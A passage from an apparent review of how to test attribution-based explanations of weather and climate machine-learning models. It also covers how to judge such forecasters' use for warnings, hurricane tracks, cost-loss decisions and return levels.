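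*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the inputs that cause an outcome from the inputs that influence the model's prediction. Suppose a fire model relies on the date because most fires in its training data happened in August. Dry vegetation helps cause the fires, but a correct explanation of this model has to name the date. An explanation that named dry vegetation instead would seem right to a fire scientist but would misdescribe how the model makes its predictions.

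### Synthetic tests with known answers

The main remedy is to invent a problem in which the contributions are known. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 grid cells and realistic correlations between places. They calculated an output for each map by adding up a separate function of each cell:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

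Each $C_i$ is a line with several bends that passes through the origin, so cell $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ compared with a map of zeros. They trained a network that explained 99% of the variance in the output, then correlated each method's attribution map with the true contributions.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, built a similar test for convolutional networks, which detect patterns in images. They made 500,000 pictures of circles and squares and trained a network to identify which shape covered more area. It was right more than 99% of the time. When the network's output was "circles", pixels in circles counted for that output and pixels in squares counted against it.

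The table gives typical correlations with the true contributions. The correlations for the shapes come from worked examples, but the methods ranked similarly across many samples.

| Method | Sea temperatures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | About 0 | Not comparable |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
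| LRP, all contributions | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Lower | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, different rules for different layers | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The gradient scores badly because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to each input, not how much each input contributed. The failure of positive-only LRP is more worrying. In one example, the method marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction, although the Atlantic had lowered it. In a flood forecast, the same fault could make dry soil look like a cause of the flood.

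One limit of these tests is that the sea-temperature function has no interactions, so they cannot show how well a method handles something like the 13 percentage points that heat and dryness add only in combination in the fire model. Another is that the known contributions belong to the invented function, which the network only approximates. Mamalakis and colleagues also applied the gradient-times-input method to a linear regression, and the explanation's correlation with the known contributions was only about 0.55. That method is exact for a linear model with a baseline of zero, so the low score came entirely from the regression's poor fit.

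The shapes test also exposed a fault that could easily affect weather data. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Several methods, including integrated gradients and most versions of LRP, then gave the inside of every shape a score of zero, because they always give that score to an input whose value is zero. Changing temperatures from kelvin to Celsius is the same kind of shift, so these methods could give a temperature of exactly 0 °C a score of zero even if it contributed to a forecast of snow.

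### References taken from physics

Newer studies use physical equations to derive a correct explanation as a reference. Higgs and colleagues did this for the Lorenz system by replacing the network with the true equations in the formulas for three kinds of explanation: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Excluding positive-only LRP, the sizes of the methods' scores correlated at 0.86–0.99 with a reference of the same kind. The correlations were only 0.19–0.33 with a reference of a different kind, so two correct explanations of the same forecast can differ greatly.

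They also suggest why the network's sensitivities could be least accurate where its forecasts were best. In calm parts of the Lorenz system, small errors grow slowly, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Where errors grow quickly, a network has to learn more of the true dynamics to forecast at all.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, found a similar gap in a simulated fluid driven by temperature differences. They trained four networks on the same simulations and compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of the simulator. All four networks forecast the fluid well, with errors below about 12% after 100 steps. In the table, a pattern similarity of 1 means the network's sensitivities have the right pattern. A map showing no sensitivity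 anywhere would have a relative error of 1.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Pattern similarity | Relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | About 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | About 2 |

The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were further from the truth than a blank map. Chen and colleagues tested whether the gradients or the network caused this error by altering the starting states and rerunning everything. Each network responded much as its own gradients predicted, so the explanations accurately described the networks. The networks had learned the wrong responses, and the Swin Transformer's were the worst of the four.

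Most hazard models have no matching adjoint. For these, Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensitivities are similar across many events, whether they predict what happens when the model is rerun with altered inputs, and whether they fit known physics. A model that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead passed all three checks. But rerunning the model tests only the explanation, not the model itself, so the Swin Transformer would have passed that check too.

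### How the baseline changes the answer

Attribution scores depend on the baseline they are measured from. These are the Shapley values for the fire model's 20% chance of fire on a hot, dry day, in percentage points, with three different baselines:

| Baseline | Risk on that day | Rise to explain | Share of heat | Share of dryness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1% | 19 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Hot day | 3% | 17 | 0 | 17 |
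| Dry day | 5% | 15 | 15 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. Compared with a hot day, the temperature has not changed, so dryness gets all 17 points. That is the right answer for a fire manager who wants to know, in the middle of a heatwave, why today is worse than yesterday. Concluding from it that heat does not matter would be a serious mistake.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed the same effect in a climate model's data. They trained a network to estimate the global average temperature, with natural variations such as El Niño removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For the simulated year 2022, it gave 15.4 °C. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the explanation had to account for the full 15.4 °C, and it mostly highlighted a broad band on either side of the equator. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the explanation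 had to account for 1.3 °C of warming, and it highlighted the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean, among other regions.

They also used two later baselines. With the 2025 baseline, which was 0.3 °C warmer, the scores were small, and were strongest over the North Pacific and Southern Oceans. With the 2070–2100 baseline, which was 2.6 °C warmer, the scores were negative over most of the globe. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the baseline mattered much more here than the method.

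Standard LRP and gradient-times-input implicitly use a baseline of zero. Zero is the long-term average if the developer has standardised the data, and something quite different if not. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline. For a record-breaking heatwave, the long-term average is often a poor choice because comparing against it mainly explains why a summer day is hot. Comparing against an ordinary hot day at the same place and time of year would show what made the model forecast a record.

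### Other checks and the faults they catch

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, brought into climate science several ways to check explanations without a known correct answer. They trained two networks to recognise which decade a simulated temperature map came from, then tested explanations of the results. They rescaled the scores so that a random explanation would get 0 and a perfect one would get 1.

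One check is to randomize the network's weights. If the attribution map for a storm looks the same afterwards, the method is mostly tracing the storm's outline and reveals little about the network. For the simpler of the two networks, scores on this test ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, and gradients did better than attribution methods. One likely reason is that many attribution methods multiply by the input, which stays the same when the weights change. An explanation can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Gradients did well here but had almost no correlation with the true contributions in the sea-temperature test.

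Another check is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Bommer and colleagues replaced up to half of each map, starting with the points ranked most important. The best attribution methods scored up to about 0.6, and gradients scored lower. The version of LRP that was most accurate in the shapes test did relatively poorly on Bommer's convolutional network, so the best method on one benchmark may not be the best for another model.

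Deletion can show that a method has highlighted irrelevant inputs, but it can't show that the best method tested has found the most important ones. It can also miss inputs that can substitute for each other. If a flood model issues a warning when either of two neighbouring gauges is high, deleting one while both are high doesn't change the warning, and a tester might conclude that neither matters. Deleting part of a weather map also creates a map unlike any real weather, so the prediction may change for that reason alone.

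One way around this is to retrain the model without the deleted inputs. *IG2* (2024) uses this test alongside synthetic data with known Shapley values. But retraining produces a different model, which may learn to use other inputs instead. Higgs and colleagues describe an air-pollution model in which a small set of inputs received about 80% of the relevance. A new model trained on only those inputs forecast about as well as the original. This shows that the inputs were enough for a good forecast, but not that the model had used them in a physically correct way.

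Testers can also add a little noise to the input and check that the explanation stays similar. All the methods passed this test easily on Bommer's simpler network, with scores of 0.85–0.93. Higgs and colleagues warn that a stable explanation can be wrong, because real weather can respond abruptly near a threshold. In the fire model, the gradient for heat jumps from 2 to 15 once the day is hot and dry enough for heat and dryness to interact, so an explanation that changed smoothly there would be wrong.

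### When methods disagree

Comparing explanation methods helps to identify results that are peculiar to one method. Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network that counted atmospheric rivers in simulated weather maps. For one map with two rivers, five methods gave results too noisy to interpret, a sixth highlighted all the westerly winds, and a seventh mostly highlighted one of the two rivers. Bommer and colleagues found that two methods disagreed about whether parts of the North Atlantic counted for or against the same prediction.

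The methods may disagree because they measure different things or use different baselines, so a disagreement does not always mean that one of them is wrong. Agreement can also be misleading. In a common type of network, basic LRP and gradient-times-input are mathematically the same, so getting the same map from both provides no more evidence than getting it from one.

### Correlated inputs and impossible weather

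Weather variables tend to change together, which makes their separate contributions hard to interpret. Suppose air temperature $a$ and ground temperature $g$ always had the same anomaly in the training data. The three models below fit those data equally well. On a day when both anomalies are 1, each model adds 10 percentage points to the fire risk, but their exact explanations are very different. The last column covers an unprecedented day when the air anomaly is 2 and the ground anomaly is still 1.

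| Model | Share of air temperature | Share of ground temperature | Added risk on the unprecedented day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10a$ | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| $5a + 5g$ | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| $30a - 20g$ | 30 | −20 | 40 |

A scientist who saw only the third model might conclude that warm ground prevents fires. The two shares add up to 10 points in every model, and this sum describes what the models learned from the data more reliably than either share alone. The separate shares are still useful because they show that the models will disagree once air and ground temperatures no longer rise and fall together, although they cannot show which model will be right.

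Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon storms that removed correlated inputs until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This works for a table with a few dozen columns, but is much harder for a global weather map, where almost every point resembles its neighbours.

Correlated inputs also cause some methods to run the model on impossible weather. Suppose the air temperature is 35 °C and the dew point is 20 °C. To measure the contribution of temperature, SHAP might replace the 35 °C with a baseline of 15 °C and keep the dew point at 20 °C. The dew point would then be 5 °C above the air temperature, which does not happen in ordinary air. The training data would contain no such case, so the model's output could be almost anything, but SHAP still includes that output in its average. Integrated gradients can have a similar problem, because a blend of two realistic weather maps may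 not be realistic.

It is unclear how much this distortion matters in practice. Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has measured it in realistic Earth system models, although early synthetic experiments suggest that it is significant. In GenCast experiments by Ueyama and colleagues, small artificial changes made heavy rain almost vanish, which shows that a good forecasting model can respond strangely to unnatural inputs. A safer approach is to change related variables together, for example by moving or weakening a whole storm.

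### Does a sensible explanation justify trust in unseen extremes?

A model that passes these checks may still fail in an event stronger than any in its training data. Someone who argues that a physically sensible explanation makes the model trustworthy in such an event has to assume four things:

1. The explanation accurately describes the model.
2. The relationship it shows is physically correct, and does not merely look familiar.
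3. The model will use the same relationship in an unprecedented event.
4. The model will also get the strength of the effect right.

The checks above mostly test the first assumption. The second is vulnerable to confirmation bias, because an expert can find a physical explanation for many maps. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, give an example from a network that predicts rain over South Korea up to six hours ahead. In one storm, moist winds from two seas met over a mountain range, and the attribution map highlighted that area. The experts thought this agreed with the physics. But the network received only radar images, coordinates and the date, with no wind or humidity data, so it may have learned only that rain often develops there.

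The third assumption is a problem even when the explanation is perfect, because an explanation describes what the model does with the inputs it is given. Suppose a fire model's training data include ordinary days, hot days and dry days, but no day that was both hot and dry. The formula $1 + 2h + 4d$ fits the data exactly, where the result is the percentage chance of fire, $h$ is 1 on hot days, $d$ is 1 on dry days, and both are otherwise 0. An explanation showing that heat and dryness each raise the risk would be accurate and sensible. But on a hot, dry day the model predicts a 7% chance of fire when the true chance is 20%. Similarly, FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones forecast weaker ones well but failed on Category 5 storms.

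The researcher could wait for the extreme event, or simulate one, and then explain the model's prediction for it. The explanation would show what the model relied on, but the researcher would still need observations or a physics-based simulation to know whether the prediction was right.

Attribution maps are also poor at revealing errors in the strength of a model's response. If a model identifies the causes of heavy rain correctly but forecasts only half the proper increase above the baseline, its Shapley values and integrated gradients will all be half as large as they should be, but their pattern will be unchanged. Researchers often rescale maps by their largest value, which makes this model's map look identical to a correct model's. The correlations in the synthetic tests would not detect the difference either.

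Real models can make this kind of error. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) compared GraphCast's rainfall with satellite estimates. GraphCast's threshold for the wettest 5% of cases was on average 9.4–9.8 mm a day too low, and the shortfall was larger for the wettest 1–2%. The study attributes this to smoothing from training on squared error. It did not examine how GraphCast produced its forecasts, so it does not show that the model had learned the right mechanism. But such smoothing could weaken the heaviest rain even in a model that had correctly learned where the moisture comes from.

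### When an explanation can justify rejecting a model

The best defence of explanations is that they can reveal a bad model, even though they cannot prove a model is good. One sensible explanation map is weak evidence that a model will handle the next record flood. But if a model clearly relies on an irrelevant clue, we have good reason to expect it to fail when that clue is missing. After the Palisades Fire, for example, a model could have identified destroyed houses from the word "unknown" in the inspection records. An accurate attribution method would have shown at once this flaw that a high test score would have hidden.

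Higgs and colleagues report that in 2026, Tian and colleagues calculated how GraphCast's forecasts responded to small changes in the starting weather and compared the results with a physics-based model. Weather moves, so a forecast for one place should depend on conditions upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities lacked the expected upstream pattern and stayed partly fixed at the forecast location. Its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too high. The gradients used to measure sensitivity were numerically exact, so the fault was not in the explanation method.

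This is a good reason not to rely on GraphCast to show how a storm would change in moister air, unless other evidence supports the result. It is a weaker reason to reject GraphCast's ordinary forecasts, which have done well in many tests. The evidence about the model's gradients is also mixed. Higgs and colleagues cite a study that used the gradients to adjust the starting conditions and cut ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The adjustments may have corrected real errors in ERA5, or they may have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself.

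Chen and colleagues point out that comparisons like Tian's use models with different grids, variables and physical processes, which could explain some of the differences. Their fluid experiment avoids this problem because the networks and the adjoint represent the same system. Although the Swin Transformer had the second-best forecast scores, the experiment would justify rejecting it for any task that depends on its response to small changes, such as producing an ensemble from altered starting states.

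An explanation can also show the limits of an otherwise useful model. Kim and colleagues averaged attribution maps for 75 cases and found that the Korean rain model used information from only about 150 km around each point. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they suggest that the model's forecasts at three hours and beyond may be guesses. This could explain why its F1 score for rain above 10 mm an hour fell from 0.60 at one hour to 0.33 at three hours and 0.13 at six.

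### Do explanations help forecasters?

Researchers have long assumed that forecasters need explanations before they will trust a learned model. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) says that building this trust requires explaining predictions in understandable terms. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) cites early evidence that non-technical explanations may affect how trustworthy users find a model.

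Kim and colleagues tested the idea with four forecasters from South Korea's weather agency. They first worked with the country's meteorological research institute and found that forecasters wanted to know how well the model performs in different types of rain, why it made a prediction, and how confident it is. They then built three versions of a display. One showed only the forecast, one added all three kinds of explanation, and one simplified the reasons and added other weather maps.

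The forecasters said they trusted the two versions with explanations more. Information about past performance and confidence helped somewhat. But they found the attribution maps hard to understand and doubted they would use them at work, where they often have to decide quickly. They also doubted they would use the confidence display. The attribution method had scored best in a deletion test, which measures fidelity, but this did not make its maps useful to these forecasters.

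With only four participants, the study can point to possible problems with a display but is too small to estimate its effect reliably. Kim and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased both trust and usefulness for decisions, but they measured opinions on a five-point scale rather than actual decisions. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. A forecaster who trusts a six-hour forecast of heavy rain more because it comes with a convincing map could be worse off. A better test would give forecasters a mix of good and bad predictions, with and without explanations, and count how often they overruled the bad ones.

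## Deciding what a model may be used for

Whether a forecast leads to better decisions depends partly on what a missed event costs compared with a false alarm. The same model can therefore be good enough for one user and not for another. The cost-loss model is the standard way to work this out. A user can pay a cost $C$ to protect against an event, or do nothing and lose $L$ if it happens. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, gives the average expense over $N$ forecasts as

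$$E = \frac{(\text{hits} + \text{false alarms})\,C + \text{misses} \times L}{N}$$

### Choosing between two forecasts of record heat

The October 2026 results of Biegert and colleagues supply the counts for record heat. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 53, missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms. Aurora forecast 27, missed 73 and raised 11 false alarms. A user who protects whenever the model forecasts a record pays

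$$\text{HRES: } 152C + 47L \qquad\qquad \text{Aurora: } 38C + 73L$$

HRES costs less than Aurora when protection costs less than about 23% of the loss ($114C < 26L$), and more above that. Never protecting costs $100L$, so Aurora is worth using only if protection costs less than about 71% of the loss ($38C < 27L$). The table gives the total cost per 100 records, in units of $L$.

| $C/L$ | HRES | Aurora | Never protect |
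|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 77 | 100 |
| 23% | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| 40% | 108 | 88 | 100 |
| 80% | 169 | 103 | 100 |

Acting on HRES forecasts becomes more expensive than never protecting when protection costs more than about 35% of the loss it would prevent. For Aurora, the limit is 71%. Each limit equals the share of the model's forecasts of record-breaking events that proved correct. Neither GraphCast nor Pangu-Weather is the cheapest choice at any cost-to-loss ratio. For cold and wind records, Aurora replaces HRES as the cheapest choice at a ratio of about 33%.

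The calculation assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, that every miss causes the same loss, and that each forecast leads to a separate decision. It also pools forecasts from one to ten days ahead over nearly all the world's land, whereas a city has to decide for one place at one lead time.

The most questionable assumption is that users take the forecasts at face value. Someone who knows that Aurora's forecasts are too mild could take protective action whenever they come within a degree of the record. Since the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes, this could remove much of the difference between them.

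### Acting on a probability

An ensemble lets each user choose the probability at which to act. If protection costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$, and the chance of the event is $p$, doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect when $p > C/L$. *GenCast* (2023) gives the example of relief supplies for extreme heat that cost a twentieth of the loss they would prevent. The supplies are then worth sending when the chance of extreme heat exceeds 5%, which means that at least three members of a 50-member ensemble predict it.

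Researchers usually summarise the benefit as relative economic value:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

"No forecast" means always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecast. In the heat-record example with $C/L$ at 10%, HRES has a value of 0.42 and Aurora 0.26.

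*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble forecast with a deterministic one for temperatures above the local 90th percentile. One day ahead, the ensemble had positive value at cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, while the deterministic forecast had positive value from 0.06 to 0.56. For strong winds, neither had any value from day seven onwards.

The rule for acting on a probability works only if the probabilities are right. Heat records in 2022 occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw IFS ensemble predicted. If that ratio applied to every forecast, a forecast chance of 4% would mean an actual chance of about 6%, and a user who acts at 5% would wrongly do nothing. Small ensembles also cannot guide decisions with very low triggers, because a 50-member ensemble cannot give a probability between zero and 2%. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling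 of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that the tested models struggled to provide value for rain and wind events at cost-loss ratios below 1%.

### When losses build up and trust runs out

Fixed costs are a poor assumption for extremes. A second flood can do more damage if the first has already weakened the defences, and people may ignore a warning after several false alarms. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for both effects. It compares HRES with ECMWF's learned model AIFS, using five-day forecasts of temperature and wind from March 2024 to March 2025.

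*AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, from Devdiscourse, describes a comparison of HRES and AIFS in six Asian and six southern European cities. AIFS was often worth more in Bangkok and Mumbai, and HRES in Rome and Athens. HRES caught more extremes and AIFS raised fewer false alarms, so in some southern European cities HRES was worth more when protection was cheap and AIFS when it was expensive. Wind forecasts had little or no value in some cases, especially when the penalties for repeated errors rose quickly.

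One year contains few severe events in any one city, and Olivetti and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, which probably helped AIFS. The rankings for individual cities are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the penalties can change which model is worth more. If each false alarm in the heat-record example also cost 10% of $L$ in lost trust, the ratio at which Aurora becomes cheaper would fall from 23% to 15%, because HRES raises 88 more false alarms than Aurora.

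### Live forecasts as a test

Live forecasts rule out data leakage because nobody can train a model on weather that has not happened yet. Leakage is harder to prevent in tests on past data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for judging forecasts for small farmers, describes a group that tests its model on 2021–2025 but also uses those years to choose the model's inputs. The model's forecasts then do much worse in operation than in the test.

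Hurricanes provide some of the best evidence from live forecasting, because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes an official comparison of forecasts after each season. The NHC began using Google DeepMind's cyclone model in 2025. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that the developers trained the model on global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms, so it did not have to learn cyclone intensity from reanalysis alone. In tests on storms from 2023–2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its developers do not fully understand how it forecasts intensity so well using data on a 28 km grid.

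The National Hurricane Center (NHC) reports in its official results for 2025 that its track forecasts generally beat most models, although the DeepMind ensemble's average was slightly better at short range. Many storms intensified rapidly, which made the NHC's intensity errors larger than usual, but its forecasters still predicted rapid intensification better than the models did. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), however, reports that learned models beat the official track forecast at nearly every forecast length. The official results deserve more weight, though the NHC is judging its own work.

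The DeepMind model's advantage over the US global model, a leading physics-based model, was much larger. Its five-day track error averaged 165 nautical miles across 13 storms in 2025, compared with 360 for the US model, according to preliminary figures from the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy reported by TechSpot.

Only preliminary figures exist for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the DeepMind model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days. Its intensity errors were similar to the NHC's. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first, Isaias, formed in October.

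Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted the track better than their physics-based counterparts. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the DeepMind model predicted intensity less accurately than the National Hurricane Center's blend of models.

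The 2026 figures are not fully independent of Google. James Franklin compiled the season's figures, and a company founded by Wallace Hogsett analysed Isaias. Both men used to work at the NHC and co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on the model. The official report on 2026 will be better evidence.

The number of storms is also small. If two models were equally good, a given one would still do better on at least ten of 13 storms about 5% of the time. CIRA's *New Publication* reports that the Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025. A given model would beat an equally good model on all three one time in eight. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett advises against judging a new tool by a single storm.

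Good results in live use also apply only to the model and variable tested. ECMWF's learned model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than using the long-term average. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. Local 10 reports that the correction so far applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters mostly use.

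### Running a physics-based model alongside

Keeping a physics-based model in use gives forecasters a second opinion. Hogsett says the two kinds of model make different types of errors, which helps forecasters see the full range of possible outcomes. If two forecasts have errors of typical size $e$ and the correlation between those errors is $\rho$, their average has a typical error of

$$e\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

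If the errors of two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the models reduces the error by 13%. If both models start from the same faulty analysis, their errors are more strongly correlated and averaging helps less.

Comparing a learned model with a physics-based one can also show when the learned model's forecast is too mild. ECMWF's *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* compares 42-hour forecasts of Storm Amy in October 2025. The learned models got the storm's structure right but made it smoother and weaker than the physics-based forecast. However, a disagreement like this does not show which model is right. For Isaias, the physics-based models were wrong, forecasting the storm too far west and a day late.

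### Hybrid systems

In many hybrids, a physics-based model makes the forecast and a learned model corrects it. Messori and colleagues describe one that cut wind-gust errors by 47%, and another that cut temperature errors by 48% and wind-speed errors by 29% in the mountains around the Beijing Winter Olympics. The best evidence comes from ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. A system that applied learned corrections to both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS came first for every variable and forecast length, ahead of six forecasting centres and AIFS itself.

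Many of these studies compare the hybrid only with the uncorrected physics-based model, which is easy to outperform. A correction learned from past errors may also fail when the weather is unlike the past, and Messori and colleagues warn that hybrids can lose skill in extreme or atypical conditions. In hybrids that nudge a physics-based model towards a learned forecast, the physics-based model simulates the local extremes, but its results still depend on the large-scale forecast being right.

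### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A forecasting centre could also have its software issue a warning when the current weather is unlike anything in the training data. A simple version measures the distance from the current state $x$ to the most similar training state:

$$D(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of variable $j$ in training state $i$, and $s_j$ is that variable's usual variation. The software would warn forecasters if $D$ were larger than its value on, say, 99% of ordinary days.

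The evidence for such warnings is mostly indirect. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which FuXi-S2S forecast Eurasian cold spells well three to four weeks ahead, but did worse when the weather pattern had few precedents in its training data. In the western United States, learned models beat physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves. These results suggest that unfamiliar weather is a risk, but not that a distance measure would identify the bad forecasts in time.

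There are good reasons to doubt that a warning about unusual conditions would reliably identify bad forecasts. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain fairly well, so a warning based on local history could have been a false alarm. A warning would also have missed the failures of the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones, because when they started from weak storms, neither the inputs nor the predicted states would have looked unusual. Comparing many forecasts would not have helped either, because all of the forecasts for Hurricane Lee underestimated its strength.

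Warnings are more promising for models with known limits. Developers can calculate the maximum output of an LSTM river model in advance. Its software could warn forecasters whenever the predicted flow approaches that maximum or the rainfall exceeds the highest value in the training data.

### Human review

Human forecasters seem to help most with intensity and consistency. The DeepMind model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts jumped around while the NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because officials cannot reverse an evacuation every six hours.

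Review can also make a good forecast worse. If the DeepMind model's five-day track errors are up to 30% smaller than the NHC's, forecasters who often depart from its track will lose accuracy. It makes sense to give them more freedom to change the intensity than the track, and to record whether their changes help. Attribution maps are unlikely to help them decide when to step in, since a bad forecast can have a sensible map.

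### Warnings, hazard maps and return levels

Warnings for the coming week are the easiest use to test because the outcome is known within days. A forecasting centre can run a new model alongside its current system for a season or more and compare their hits, misses and false alarms at the thresholds that trigger action. This gives good evidence on ordinary storms and moderate heatwaves. A season may contain no record-breaking events, so for those the centre still needs a fallback and tests that withhold such events from training.

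Hazard maps for planning need tests in regions left out of the model's training data, and probabilities that match how often the hazard occurs. A model trained on equal numbers of burned and unburned places can give a risk of 80% where the true yearly risk is 0.4%. If protection costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, a planner who believes the map will pay for protection that is not worth its cost. Results from using the map come too slowly to correct this mistake, because it can take decades of fires to show that a map is wrong, and people will have built houses in the meantime.

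Return levels for insurance and engineering are the hardest to check. A structure built to withstand a 100-year flood has a 39% chance of meeting a larger one in 50 years. If that flood is actually a 50-year event, the chance is 64%, but a few decades without such a flood would not reveal the error. Good forecasts for next week are almost no evidence that a model's return levels are right, because return levels depend on how often rare events occur over many years. The relevant evidence comes from long simulations by several physics-based models, checked against observed moderate extremes.

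Return levels also need realistic uncertainty ranges. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates future economic losses and deaths from such events. Its 95% interval for losses by the end of 2029 runs from 42% below the central estimate to twice that estimate. The intervals showed that a loss as large as the worst on record could happen by late 2026, although the central estimates made one seem implausible within six years. An insurer who relied only on the central estimate could hold too little capital.

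### What a reliability report should state

Messori and colleagues recommend separate results for extremes within and beyond the training data, identical starting conditions for all models, and a reference independent of them. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* asks developers to describe exactly how they separated training and test data, and to check that users understand the forecasts. Together with the tests described above, this suggests that a reliability report should state:

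- the intended use, the definition of the extreme event and the reference data
- the years and places used for training, fine-tuning, choosing the model and testing
- the number of independent events, not just grid cells or forecasts
- hits, misses and false alarms at each forecast length, and the cost-loss ratios at which the model beats the current system
- how well calibrated the probabilities of extremes are, or the uncertainty range of each return level
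- results for events beyond the training data, and whether similar events from other regions remained in it
- live results for the exact version in use, and who checked them
- the method, baseline and fidelity checks behind any explanation
- the conditions in which the model is known to fail, and what users should rely on instead
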